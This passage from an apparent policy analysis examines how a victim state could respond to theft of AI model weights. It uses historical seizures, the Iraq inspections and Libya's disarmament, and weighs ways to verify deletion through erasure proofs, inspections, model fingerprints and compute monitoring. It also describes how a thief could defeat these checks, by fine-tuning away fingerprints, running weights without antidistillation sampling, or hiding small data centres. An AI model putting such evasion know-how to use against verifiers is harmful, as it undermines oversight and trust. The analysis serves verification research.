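The United States learned of the copy at an air show in Moscow in August 1947. When three bombers flew past, Western observers assumed they were the three captured B-29s. Then a fourth aircraft appeared, a passenger version the Americans had never built, and the observers realised the Soviets were making their own. The Soviet fleet eventually grew to 845 Tu-4s, and one dropped an atomic bomb in a test in October 1951. The Tu-4 could reach New York or Chicago only on a one-way flight, but the United States still spent heavily on new air defences. By the mid-1950s, jet bombers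 had made the Tu-4 obsolete.

North Korea still holds the USS *Pueblo*, an American spy ship that its navy captured on 23 January 1968. The attack killed one sailor. North Korea took the other 82 men prisoner and seized NSA encryption machines.

The United States came closer to using force over the *Pueblo* than over any other captured object discussed here. The National Security Archive has published documents that include plans for a naval blockade, major air strikes and the use of nuclear weapons. President Lyndon Johnson also considered mining the harbour where the ship lay and launching a ground attack across part of the border between the two Koreas, according to The National Interest's *Second Korean War Avoided*. The nuclear plan was never a realistic option. Johnson had asked for a study of every possible response, and such studies routinely included a nuclear plan, as 38 North's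 *The Myth of North Korea, the USS Pueblo, and Nuclear War* (2018) explains.

The United States knew exactly where the ship was and could have sunk it with air strikes, but this would not have freed the crew and might have led North Korea to kill them. It also would not have destroyed any equipment that the North Koreans had already taken ashore. The White House adviser Walt Rostow listed the government's aims in a *Report on Meeting of the Advisory Group*. The first was to recover the men and, "if possible", the ship. He also listed keeping South Korea willing to send more troops to Vietnam and avoiding a second front in Asia. The outside advisers at the meeting all thought that diplomacy might work and opposed military action at that stage.

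Johnson settled for a show of force. He deployed three aircraft carriers and hundreds of combat aircraft, and called up about 14,000 reservists. The Soviet Union did not want a war either. It reminded North Korea that their treaty was defensive and offered to help free the crew if the United States pulled its forces back.

North Korea captured the USS Pueblo, an American intelligence ship, in January 1968. During 11 months of talks over the crew, it demanded a signed apology and an admission of spying. In December an American general announced that the document was false, then signed it, and North Korea released the crew that day. It kept the ship, which it still shows to visitors in Pyongyang.

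The Americans had some hope of limiting the damage, because the encryption machines were of little use without the lists of secret settings, which the navy changed regularly. But an American naval officer, John Walker, had recently begun selling those lists to the Soviet Union. If North Korea shared the machines, as it probably did, the Soviets could read a great many American naval messages. For the 17 years until the FBI arrested Walker in 1985, American officials could have wrongly believed that they had dealt with the loss.

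Iran also kept an American drone that it captured. In early December 2011, an RQ-170 stealth drone on a CIA spying mission came down about 140 miles inside the country. Iran said it had brought the drone down by electronic warfare, while American officials said it had malfunctioned. American newspapers reported that the US government had considered sending a team to recover or destroy it, but decided that this was too likely to start a larger conflict.

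The United States then asked Iran to return the spy drone. "We'll see how the Iranians respond," President Obama said, though the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. asks Iran to return spy drone* (2011) reported that officials expected a refusal. Iran refused and complained that Obama should have apologised. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran rejects U.S. request to return spy drone* (2011) reported that American officials doubted Iran could copy the drone's most advanced features but worried that it might offer the drone to China.

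The following April, an Iranian general tried to prove that Iran had got into the drone's systems by listing places it had been for repairs and testing, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran says it has taken data from U.S. drone* (2012). Iran said it was building a copy. In 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that, according to Israeli officers, was based on the RQ-170. Its shape was similar, but that does not show that Iran had copied the sensors or stealth coating.

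### Stolen knowledge

The Soviet theft of American atomic secrets is probably the most important technology theft on record, and the United States never demanded anything back. The main spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked on the bomb at Los Alamos as part of the British team. Fuchs and others gave Moscow a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, followed that design closely. Historians generally think the spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

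The United States identified Fuchs by decoding old Soviet telegrams, and it wanted to keep the decoding secret. Fuchs confessed in early 1950, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison. American prosecutors then pursued a network that included David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos, and Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, whom the government executed in 1953. The Soviet news agency said its government had never heard of Fuchs.

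Once the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, an American ultimatum over the spying would have been pointless, because Soviet scientists could not unlearn how to build the weapon. The United States could still have demanded that the Soviet Union dismantle its bombs and reactors, but that would have meant threatening war over the whole Soviet nuclear programme, with the spying only a pretext. Much of the spying had also taken place while the two countries were allies, and the most damaging spy was a British citizen.

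Some Americans did want a war, but their reason was the Soviet bomb itself. Time's *Background For War* (1950) set out the case for a preventive attack, on the grounds that the American lead in atomic weapons would never be greater and the Soviets might soon have a couple of hundred bombs, enough to destroy the centres of American industry. This argument, printed in a magazine for the general public, is the commitment problem described earlier. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel peace, and the State Department disowned the speech. The Air Force suspended a general who had talked to a reporter about bombing Soviet atomic sites.

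The idea of preventive war against the Soviet Union had been around since 1945, before anyone had exposed Fuchs. Gentile, a historian of American air power, found that military leaders were often cryptic about it because striking first went against a strong American ideal. President Truman responded to the Soviet test by supporting work on a hydrogen bomb and ordering a review of American strategy, according to *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of the official Paul Nitze. The review, known as NSC-68, rejected preventive war. It judged that an atomic attack would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender, that Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

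The theft of centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s did not lead to an ultimatum either. In May 1972 A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch engineering firm that worked for Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German consortium enriching uranium for power stations. Khan visited Urenco's plant at Almelo within a week of starting, according to a chronology by the Carnegie Endowment (2005). In 1974 he helped translate secret documents about Urenco's newest centrifuges. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 with designs and the names of suppliers, and used them to build a plant that could enrich uranium for bombs.

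Pakistan's centrifuge programme was well advanced by the time the Netherlands' partners understood what had happened. In 1980 a British member of parliament asked why the Dutch had not told Britain about the security breaches until four years after learning of them. Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, replied that a confidential Dutch report dealt with how far Dutch officials had understood the significance of Khan's activities, according to Hansard (1980), the record of the British Parliament. The published version of the report mentioned a Dutch company's export of 6,500 special steel tubes for Pakistan's centrifuges but did not name the company. A law student identified the company and wrote about it in a university newspaper, according to an American cable in the National Security Archive's *The Khan Affair*.

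The Dutch security service was suspicious of Khan by 1975, and his employer moved him to less sensitive work that autumn. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch to let Khan go so that it could watch him. If Lubbers was right, the two governments could have prevented at least part of the loss before Khan left, but chose to gather intelligence instead.

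No owner seems to have asked for the designs back, and asking would have done little good, since Khan and his colleagues had already learned from them. The Urenco partners tightened their security. The United States, which did not own the designs, wanted Pakistan to stop enriching uranium, and it cut off aid in April 1979. But it soon needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and resumed aid on a large scale. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but he won on appeal because the authorities had not served the summons properly. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Inspectors later found centrifuges based on Urenco's designs in Iran and Libya, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets*.

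### What the owners recovered

| Case | What the owner demanded | Threats and pressure | What came back | What the other side gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-29 bombers, 1944 | The crews; the aircraft half-heartedly, if at all | Diplomatic pressure | The crews | Enough to build 845 bombers |
| Atomic secrets, exposed in 1950 | Nothing | Prosecutions; public talk of preventive war | Nothing | A working bomb design |
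| USS *Pueblo*, 1968 | The crew and the ship | A large show of force | The crew, after 11 months | Encryption machines and documents |
| Centrifuge designs, 1970s | Nothing, though the US wanted enrichment to stop | A US aid cut, later reversed | Nothing | Designs and lists of suppliers |
| MiG-25, 1976 | The aircraft and the pilot | Seized fishing boats, diplomatic threats | The aircraft, in crates, after ten weeks | Details of its construction, radar and tactics |
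| EP-3, 2001 | The crew and the aircraft | Diplomatic pressure | The crew after 11 days, the aircraft in pieces after three months | Whatever the crew had not destroyed |
| RQ-170 drone, 2011 | The drone | None in public | Nothing | Its shape and perhaps some data |
| Underwater drone, 2016 | The drone | A public protest | The drone, after five days | Very little |

The owners recovered their people in all three cases in which another state held them against their will. They recovered the object in three of six cases and never recovered knowledge. The most likely explanation is that people, objects and knowledge differed in value to the state that held them. Prisoners are useful mainly for bargaining, so a government will usually release them for an apology or another concession. An aircraft loses much of its value once engineers have examined it, so Japan and China gave up little by sending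 theirs back. The Soviet Union still needed the B-29s as models for a copy, and North Korea and Iran wanted to keep what they had captured for propaganda.

Threats of force did little in any of these cases. The largest show of force, over the *Pueblo*, did not get the ship back, and the crew came home only after the United States signed a false confession. Gromyko's threats may have made Japan a little more anxious to finish with the MiG, but Japan had promised from the start to return it. Coercion has succeeded most clearly in cases such as the Cuban missile crisis, where the other side had built the weapons itself.

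A few cases fit the rule less well. Belenko never went back to the Soviet Union, but he did not want to. Australia returned the documents its agents had seized from East Timor's lawyer, and those were pure information. But Australian officials may still remember anything they read, and the dispute was between friendly countries that could go to court. Libya is the best counterexample. It gave up its copied centrifuges as part of a wider bargain, though not to Urenco, which shows that a state can surrender stolen technology it has not yet learned to use well.

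Owners sometimes made the stolen knowledge less useful, as the Soviet Union did with its new radar. Fixing software flaws after the theft of an AI model would be a similar step, but an owner can be wrong about how well this has worked, as in the Walker case.

These cases are famous ones, not a representative sample, so the success rates mean very little. Disputes that end quickly tend not to become famous. When Gromyko complained to Kosaka about the MiG, he cited two American aircraft that had ended up in Soviet territory and that the Soviets had soon returned, one of them during the Vietnam War. Hardly anyone remembers either. The cases also exclude thefts that the owner never noticed or that both governments kept secret. The United States was involved in all eight disputes, and much of the evidence comes from its archives.

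The lack of war in these disputes is also not very reassuring. Most of the lost technology was not nearly worth fighting a war over. The atomic bomb was the exception, but the United States learned about the main spies only after the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb. So no government in these cases discovered, while it might still have had time to act, that a rival had taken something that could change the balance of power.

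Finally, a thief of model weights would get a perfect copy of a working system, which none of the thieves in these cases did. The Soviet Union had three intact B-29s and still needed two years and a large part of its aircraft industry to build its own.

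## Can deletion be proved?

A government that agreed to delete a stolen AI model would still have to convince the victim that it had done so. The victim's inspectors could watch technicians crush the disks, but destroying a particular disk proves only that one copy is gone, and the victim needs to know that none remains anywhere. In 1962 the Americans could check the missiles leaving Cuba against the number the Soviets had declared. A similar count of deleted files would prove little, because the thief could have made another copy beforehand.

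### Erasing a known device

The most rigorous methods apply to a single device. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) describes a "proof of secure erasure", which gives a verifier evidence that a device has wiped its memory. In its simplest form, the verifier sends the device as much random data as its memory can hold. Random data can't be compressed, so the device can store all of it only by overwriting what was there before. The verifier then asks for a short string that depends on all the random data and on a number the verifier has just chosen. If the device returns the right answer in time, it has no room left for anything else.

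A cheat could pass this test by keeping the stolen file on one computer and having a second computer store the random data and compute the answer. Earlier designs therefore assumed that the device was cut off from outside help. Bursuc and colleagues showed that this isolation is unnecessary if the device's link to any helper is relatively slow.

These protocols are still at an early stage. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) tested several of them on cheap internet-connected devices, including one that saves computation by erasing only a small fraction of the memory. There seems to be no published test on anything like a data centre. Better protocols would not help much anyway, because a victim with access to the disks could destroy them, and no protocol can prove the erasure of a disk that the thief withholds.

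### Searching for other copies

Inspectors could look for those disks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as usable now, but says it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding kind of inspection would combine short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample hardware and constant monitoring designed to catch deception. The paper cites a judgement that this is not yet feasible.

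A search for weights would be harder than a search for chips. Inspectors could compute a hash, a short string that identifies a file, for every large file they found and compare it with the hash of the stolen weights. But the hashes would not match if the thief had encrypted the file or changed even one number in it. The thief could also keep the file on a few disks in a military base or an embassy safe.

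Clean searches should still reassure the victim somewhat. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the thief has hidden a copy, and that each round of inspection would find such a copy with probability 0.3. A hidden copy would survive five rounds with probability 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a copy exists after five clean rounds is

(0.5 × 0.17) / (0.5 × 0.17 + 0.5) ≈ 14%.

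The answer depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Initial chance of a hidden copy | Chance that a round would find it | After 5 clean rounds | After 10 clean rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.3 | 14% | 3% |
| 90% | 0.3 | 60% | 20% |
| 10% | 0.3 | 2% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 0.05 | 44% | 37% |
| 50% | 0.6 in half of possible hiding places, 0 in the rest | 34% | 33% |

The last row is probably the most realistic. If inspectors can't reach half of the likely hiding places, the first round is as informative as in the top row, but the chance of a hidden copy never falls below a third, however many rounds follow.

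A 14% chance is slightly less than the chance of rolling a six. Some governments would accept that risk, especially since an attack would be no more likely to find a copy that inspectors had missed. If each round took a month, the victim might also have a better model by the end of the fifth and so care less about the old one.

Other governments would not accept it. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, the American vice president, Dick Cheney, argued in 2001 that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to treat it as a certainty. In the top row of the table, it would take 13 clean rounds to bring the probability of cheating below 1%. Officials' initial suspicions would also affect how they read the same reports. After five clean rounds, an official who began at 90% would still think that the thief was probably cheating,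 while one who began at 10% would consider the matter settled.

### Iraq, 1991–2003

Iraq was the fullest test of whether a state can prove it has got rid of something. In April 1991, after its defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave Iraq 15 days to declare its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq then had to give them up under international supervision. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) dealt with the nuclear programme, and a new commission, UNSCOM, dealt with the rest.

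UNSCOM inspectors could go anywhere in Iraq without notice, interview scientists, copy records and take samples, according to the *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) by UNMOVIC, which replaced UNSCOM in 1999. The inspectors later installed cameras and kept teams in the country. By 1994 Iraq had destroyed about 22,000 filled chemical munitions and 690 tons of chemical agents under their supervision.

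But Iraq had also destroyed weapons in secret. It had declared 48 operational missiles and kept back another 85, along with all its biological weapons, according to an UNSCOM account published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008). In March 1992 Iraq admitted keeping some weapons but said it had destroyed them the previous summer. It had made no written or visual record of the destruction because, it later explained, "it was not foreseen that Iraq needed to prove the destruction to anybody".

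Iraq's account was only partly true. It said that it had destroyed 15 missile warheads at Nibai on 9 July 1991, but aerial photographs from that day showed no warheads and no sign of destruction. It also gave a false date for the destruction of some missile launchers, coached witnesses to support that date, and corrected it only in 1997. After that, the inspectors had little reason to believe any claim that Iraq could not document.

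Inspectors sometimes saw evidence without recognising it. In September 1991 they visited Al Hakam, Iraq's main biological weapons plant, which Iraq described as a civilian facility. They noticed its air defences and bunkers, but their samples came back negative. The next month, chemical weapons inspectors supervised the destruction of dozens of empty bombs without realising that Iraq had made them for biological agents. Iraq did not admit producing such agents at Al Hakam until July 1995, when inspectors were pressing it to account for its imported growth medium (food for bacteria). After Hussein Kamel, the former head of Iraq's military industries, defected that August, Iraq also admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with the agents and released many documents it had hidden.

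Inspectors never fully accounted for the biological weapons that Iraq said it had destroyed. In January 2003 Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, told the Security Council that Iraq had no convincing evidence of having destroyed its declared 8,500 litres of anthrax, and that there were strong signs it had kept some, according to Scoop's *Security Council Briefed By Chief UN Weapons Experts*. In February Iraq was still digging up bomb fragments to support its story. By the time the inspectors left in March, they had verified 128 of the 157 biological bombs that Iraq said it had destroyed.

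The United States and its allies invaded that month. The American-led Iraq Survey Group later found that Iraq had essentially destroyed its weapons capability in 1991. The group could search an occupied country, and many of the responsible officials were in custody. Even so, its head, Charles Duelfer, told the US Senate in October 2004 that it could not "definitively answer some questions about possible retained stocks", though he judged that none existed, RFE/RL reported.

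Iraq was partly to blame for the doubts. Saddam Hussein kept others guessing to deter Iran, and until late 2002 many senior Iraqi officers did not know whether their country had weapons of mass destruction, according to another RFE/RL report on Duelfer's findings. A state that had deleted a stolen model might see a similar advantage in leaving its rivals unsure whether it still had a copy.

The inspections in Iraq achieved a great deal. According to the Arms Control Association, a UN panel concluded in 1999 that most of the banned programmes were gone but that important issues remained. Monitoring also seems to have stopped Iraq from starting again. According to UNMOVIC, Iraq halted its hidden missile projects once the monitoring system was working, and did further banned missile work only between 1999 and 2002, when the inspectors were away. The inspectors were much better at detecting continuing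 activity than at accounting for old stocks.

Iraq's bacteria are the closest parallel to a stolen file, because they multiply and one vial can supply a whole weapons programme. Iraq had imported 103 vials of reference strains. It handed over 90 unopened and said it had used the other 13. UNMOVIC considered it virtually impossible to account for everything grown from the opened vials, so its remedy was to monitor Iraq for any sign of production.

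Checking that a thief had deleted stolen AI weights would be even harder than checking that Iraq had disposed of its anthrax. Inspectors found anthrax spores in the soil at Al Hakam in 1996, five years after Iraq said it had disposed of its stocks, but a copied file leaves no such residue. Iraq also had to let the inspectors in because it had just lost a war and was under heavy sanctions.

### Why inspections threaten secrets

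Iraq may have withheld information partly because it feared that other states would use the inspections to spy. In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that this problem is much worse for AI. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control for two reasons. Its civilian and military uses look almost identical, so inspectors can't tell them apart without examining the systems closely. It is also so widely used in the economy and the armed forces that a close examination would reveal far more than whether a state was complying.

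Vaynman and Volpe say states could let the IAEA into nuclear power stations at an acceptable risk because inspectors there learn little about a country's conventional forces. Inspectors of advanced AI models, however, would probably need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the models, so Vaynman and Volpe consider proposals for an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed.

The first reason matters less if the victim wants complete deletion, because the victim would object to a copy in a hospital as well as one in an army headquarters. But the same reason would make a narrower promise, such as not using the stolen model for military purposes, almost impossible to check. The second reason applies fully, because inspectors looking for one file would have to search the storage of every important laboratory in the country, including the thief's own best models. The United States would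 hardly let Chinese inspectors search OpenAI's servers to show that it had not stolen a Chinese model.

Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would require military AI to carry watermarks or run on distinct hardware. This might make declared military systems easier to monitor, but it would do little about a stolen model, because a thief that denied having one would not label it.

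### Recognising the stolen model

A victim that could not search the thief's files could test how the thief's models behave. Before any theft, a developer can train a fingerprint into its model, such as an odd answer to a secret question. If a rival's model gives the same answer, it is probably a copy or derived from one. A different answer is much weaker evidence that the model is not a copy, since the thief may have trained it further and erased the fingerprint, perhaps by accident.

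Some fingerprints are quite fragile. *EverTracer* (2025) reports tests in which researchers gave fingerprinted models some further training, called fine-tuning, on public sets of 6,000 to 52,000 examples. The detection rate for one earlier method fell to nearly 0%, and another's fell to 0% on some models. Fingerprints based on memorised text lasted better. *KinGuard* (2026) reports success rates between 69% and 100% for a newer method after similar training. But both papers used LLaMA 2, a much smaller model from 2023, and 52,000 examples is very little training by a state's standards. Nobody has shown that a fingerprint would survive months of work by engineers trying to remove it.

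Even a durable fingerprint would expose a thief only if the thief let outsiders use the model, for example by selling it to the public under another name.

### Models that the stolen model helped to train

A thief that had already used the "take and transfer" approach described earlier would keep much of its gain even after honestly deleting the stolen model. It could have had the stolen model write practice problems, grade a weaker model's answers and produce worked solutions for that model to imitate. Suppose the stolen model scored 100 on some test, and the weaker model scored 80 before this training and 95 after it. Deleting the stolen model would then take away only 5 of the 20 points the thief had gained.

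Distilling the stolen model into another one need not take long. Anthropic's threshold for a successful distillation attempt is roughly 10,000 transcripts. If each were 10,000 tokens long, one copy of the stolen model, generating 2,000 tokens a second by handling many requests at once, would produce them all in about 14 hours. Training another model on them might take days or weeks. The thief would also have better material than companies that distil a model through its public service, because it could see the model's full reasoning and the probability the model gave to every possible next word. Nobody could cut off the thief's access, either.

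*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) describes a way to detect models trained on another model's outputs. As the original model writes, the owner's software slightly favours certain words, chosen so that a model trained on the text will favour them too. The owner can then test a suspect model for this bias, and the paper reports that the test works reliably. However, the bias comes from the software that selects each word, not the weights. A thief that ran the stolen weights with its own software would produce text without the bias.

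The victim could demand that the thief delete these later models too, but the two sides would have to agree on which ones. The thief's engineers would have built some version of them anyway, and no known test can measure how much the stolen model contributed to a later one. A similar difficulty arose with Iraq, which kept the knowledge needed to resume making chemical weapons, according to Survey Group findings reported in The Independent.

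### Monitoring chips instead of files

UNSCOM uncovered Iraq's biological programme partly by tracing a bulky import, growth medium. The AI equivalent is compute. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) conclude that chips are the easiest of AI's resources to account for, because they are specialised and take up a lot of space. Algorithms and datasets take up very little, as do weights.

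The strongest argument for monitoring compute is that a stolen model is much less useful to a state that cannot run it at scale. On Dean's assumption of 2 terabytes, the weights would fill the memory of 25 H100s, widely used Nvidia chips with 80 gigabytes each. Allowing for working memory, one copy would need about 32 chips, or four standard servers. A thousand copies would need about 32,000 chips and 32 megawatts of power. Training a large successor also takes a great deal of compute. If the victim could be confident that none of the thief's large data centres was running the model at scale or training a successor, it might not need to worry so much about a hidden copy of the weights.

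Large data centres are hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that outsiders can mostly detect sites with at least 10,000 H100s or the equivalent, which draw about 10 megawatts and need conspicuous cooling equipment. They cite a test in which a program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel. One with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre shipping container and could hold three copies of the stolen model.

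The thief would not necessarily hide a data centre, however. It could run the stolen model in a well-known one and claim that it was one of its own. Under the framework that Baker and colleagues propose, the thief would have to declare what its large data centres were running, and verifiers would check four things:

- that the declared models really produced the outputs the thief says they did
- that those models have the required properties, which here would mean that they are not the stolen model or trained from it
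- that the declared work accounts for all the computing in the known data centres
- that there are no large hidden ones.

Verifiers could rerun samples of the declared work and compare the total declared work with the data centre's power use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records a hash and a time for all data entering or leaving a data centre. On request, the operator must show that its declared work matches the record. The verifier could also test the thief's models on a small group of computers that both sides guard, so that neither could steal from the other. Such testing is the best available answer to Vaynman and Volpe's objection about secrecy, although the verifier would still need a reliable fingerprint to recognise the stolen model or its successors.

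Most of this equipment does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues say many of the technologies still need to be built or tested against determined cheats. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimated that secure hardware for confirming which model a data centre is running was one to four years away. A theft in late 2026 would therefore come too early for the best version of this system. The thief would also have to accept foreign monitoring of all its large data centres.

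Hidden data centres also remain a problem. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that if a state actively conceals its sites, outsiders cannot rule out a hidden one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Researchers at Epoch AI have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the rest but might still leave around a million unaccounted for. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines undersea sites, though it is unclear whether anyone could build one big enough to train a frontier model.

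The biggest weakness of monitoring compute is that some dangerous uses may not need many chips. Baker and colleagues designed their system for activities that use thousands of chips for several months, and they accept that a frontier model might be dangerous on a smaller scale. A few copies might be enough to find a serious flaw in the software that runs a power grid. Monitoring would limit the thief's use of the model in research or the economy, but it would protect the victim less against a small, secret cyber operation.

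Until better equipment exists, a victim would depend mainly on satellites, spies, interviews and whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues note that methods involving people need relatively little preparation, but that their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A project running thousands of copies would need engineers, suppliers and guards, any of whom might talk or defect, as Hussein Kamel did. A handful of trusted officers running four servers would be much less likely to give the secret away.

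## Why neither side can trust a settlement

Even if inspectors could prove that a thief had deleted every copy of a stolen AI model, the two governments might still fail to reach a settlement. It would also depend on what each government did for years afterwards, so each would have to trust the other.

### What each side would have to promise

The victim would want the thief to promise not to steal the next model. But the thief would still have the hackers and informants who took the first one, and once it had deleted its copy and fallen behind again, it would have as much reason to steal as before. The victim could threaten to punish a second theft, but the penalty would have to be very large if the thief expected to escape notice. If a new model is worth 10 to the thief and the victim has a 20% chance of catching it, a penalty below 50 would not deter the theft.

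The victim would also want the thief not to use what it had learned. But the thief's engineers could not forget what they knew about the model, and their government could at most move them to other work.

In return for deleting the model, the thief would want the victim to lift its sanctions and make no further demands. But deletion might amount to admitting the theft, which would give the victim grounds for new penalties. The victim could also quickly reimpose the old sanctions, while the thief would have to steal the model again to get it back.

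Finally, the thief would want the victim not to exploit its lead. This matters less if the victim demands only deletion, which would roughly return the thief to its position before the theft. But a victim that feared another theft might also demand limits on the thief's chips or a halt to its most advanced research. The thief would then give up its means of catching up and have to accept whatever the victim did with a growing lead. The same commitment problem can make preventive war tempting, though here it is the thief that fears the other side's future power.

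### Goliath's curse

Strong states have particular trouble with such promises. In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) argues that a state that gives in to a threat loses what it hands over and also gets a reputation for yielding, which invites more demands. The state making the threat can compensate for this by asking for less or offering something in return. But Sechser thinks strong states tend to underestimate how much compensation is needed, so their threats fail.

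Sechser's main example is the 1939 dispute over Finnish islands, mentioned earlier. Stalin also wanted a naval base at Hanko and a new border near Leningrad, and his negotiators kept asking which islands Finland might give up. He believed the Finns would not dare to fight, and barely reduced his demands. The war that followed killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers. Refusing also hurt Finland, which eventually ceded more than Stalin had originally asked for.

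Sechser argues in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* that strong states also make larger demands. Suppose a victim of AI theft can demand deletion alone, which is worth 6 to it and which the thief has a 75% chance of accepting. It can instead demand deletion and a halt to the thief's own research, which is worth 10 but has only a 50% chance of being accepted. If the thief refuses, they fight. Fighting is worth −4 to a weak victim, so the smaller demand is worth 3.5 on average and the larger one 3. Fighting is worth 2 to a strong victim, so the smaller demand is worth 5 on average and the larger one 6. The strong victim therefore makes the larger demand and is more likely to end up fighting.

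Cebul and colleagues offer a simpler explanation than reputation for why weaker states resist. The weaker state may expect the stronger one to make more demands whether or not it gives in, so it might as well keep what it has. After a theft, a secret deal would protect a thief that was worried about its reputation, but it would not reassure one that thought the victim's ambitions were unlimited.

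Cebul and colleagues tested their theory in 2018 on 1,028 Americans. Participants read about an imaginary crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognise China's claim to islands that Japan controls. Some read that China had the stronger forces in the region, and others that the United States did. The researchers also varied whether China had kept to an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or had pressed for more.

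Respondents found China's threat more believable when China had military superiority, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, but found its promise to stop there less believable, by about 0.2 points. When China had a record of keeping its deal with Vietnam, they found the promise about 0.3 points more believable and the threat no less believable, and they were about 13% less willing to resist.

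Power helped China overall in this experiment, so Goliath's curse is at most a tendency. The respondents were ordinary citizens, not officials, and the dispute was over islands. But the experiment suggests that a victim known for stopping at one demand would find it easier to get a stolen model deleted. The thief's record would matter too, and American officials already believe that China broke its 2015 promise on commercial hacking.

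Treisman (2004) argues that a state with limited resources and many potential enemies can sensibly appease one of them to deter the rest, and that observers will not necessarily see this as weakness. This argument seems less relevant to the United States and China, since each would mainly fear further demands from the other.

### Libya's bargain

Libya shows how a strong state can win enough trust to get a dangerous programme dismantled, and how that trust can prove misplaced. Its leader, Muammar Qaddafi, had pursued nuclear weapons for decades. He continued after American air strikes hit one of his homes in 1986. According to Pauly, he did so because the United States seemed to want him gone whatever he did.

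By the late 1990s the United States and Britain had separated their two main demands of Libya. The UN would lift its sanctions if Libya handed over two suspects in the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. American sanctions would depend on Libya's weapons programmes. Libya handed over the suspects in April 1999, and the UN suspended its sanctions.

Secret talks about Libya's weapons began in 2003. Qaddafi feared a trap, especially after the invasion of Iraq. That October, American and British intelligence seized a shipment of centrifuge parts on its way to Libya. They told the Libyans in private instead of announcing it, and Qaddafi's son later said this discretion had reassured his father. The negotiators also hid the talks from Israel and American officials who might have wrecked them. Qaddafi hesitated again in December, when American troops captured Saddam Hussein, and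 the British prime minister, Tony Blair, telephoned to reassure him. On 19 December Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles.

Both sides kept the bargain for several years. The United States lifted most of its sanctions and restored diplomatic relations, and in 2006 Britain and Libya promised in writing not to use force against each other. In 2011, Qaddafi's forces tried to crush an uprising. The United States, Britain and their allies bombed those forces under a UN mandate to protect civilians, and the rebels overthrew and killed Qaddafi. In Pauly's view, the United States and Britain both broke their assurances.

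In March 2011, during the bombing of Libya, a North Korean foreign ministry spokesman said that the United States had used "sweet words" such as "guarantee of security" to disarm the country, according to *Koreans say Libya proves need for strong defense*, an article in the American communist newspaper Workers World. The spokesman called Libya's disarmament an "invasion tactic", PRI (2011) reported, and said that having one's own strength was "the only way to keep the peace", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The “Libya Model” and What’s Next in North Korea*. After its nuclear test in 2013, North Korea said that the "tragic consequences" for countries that had abandoned their nuclear programmes proved its own decision right, according to TRANSCEND Media Service's *North Korea Cites ‘Tragedy’ of Countries That Give Up Nuclear Programs*.

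These statements are weak evidence that Libya changed North Korean policy, since North Korea had already tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009 and had a strong motive to justify keeping them. Qaddafi also might not have survived even if he had refused the bargain. His nuclear programme was far from producing a bomb in 2003, and the bargain brought him more than seven years of better relations with the West. But Libya's fate would still frighten a government deciding whether to give up a stolen model, because it would know that Qaddafi disarmed and that two of the countries that had promised to leave him alone helped to overthrow him.

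A victim of AI theft could still copy the methods that worked in 2003. It could keep its demand for deletion separate from disputes over trade or Taiwan, so that the thief would get some relief for deleting the model even if the two states disagreed about everything else. It could also stop its own hardliners and allies from imposing new penalties during the talks.

Pauly argues that Libya became more willing to confess once it saw how much the Americans and British already knew, because a confession would give away little more. Sharing evidence in private would be riskier after the theft of an AI system, because a victim that told the thief which copies it had found would also reveal which ones it had missed.

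### Making restraint believable

Libya needed a promise that would outlast the leaders who made it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how a state could make such a promise. They imagine that the United States is about to acquire AI powerful enough to let the country get its way on everything and stay dominant indefinitely. They doubt this is possible, but a rival that believed otherwise might attack first. The United States would therefore want to promise not to use its AI to threaten the rival's survival.

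Two problems make this promise hard to believe. The "power shift" problem is that the promise has to hold after the United States has become much stronger, when a penalty that looks large today might seem trivial. The "type shift" problem is that the government's intentions may change, because new leaders take over or existing ones become more ambitious as their power grows.

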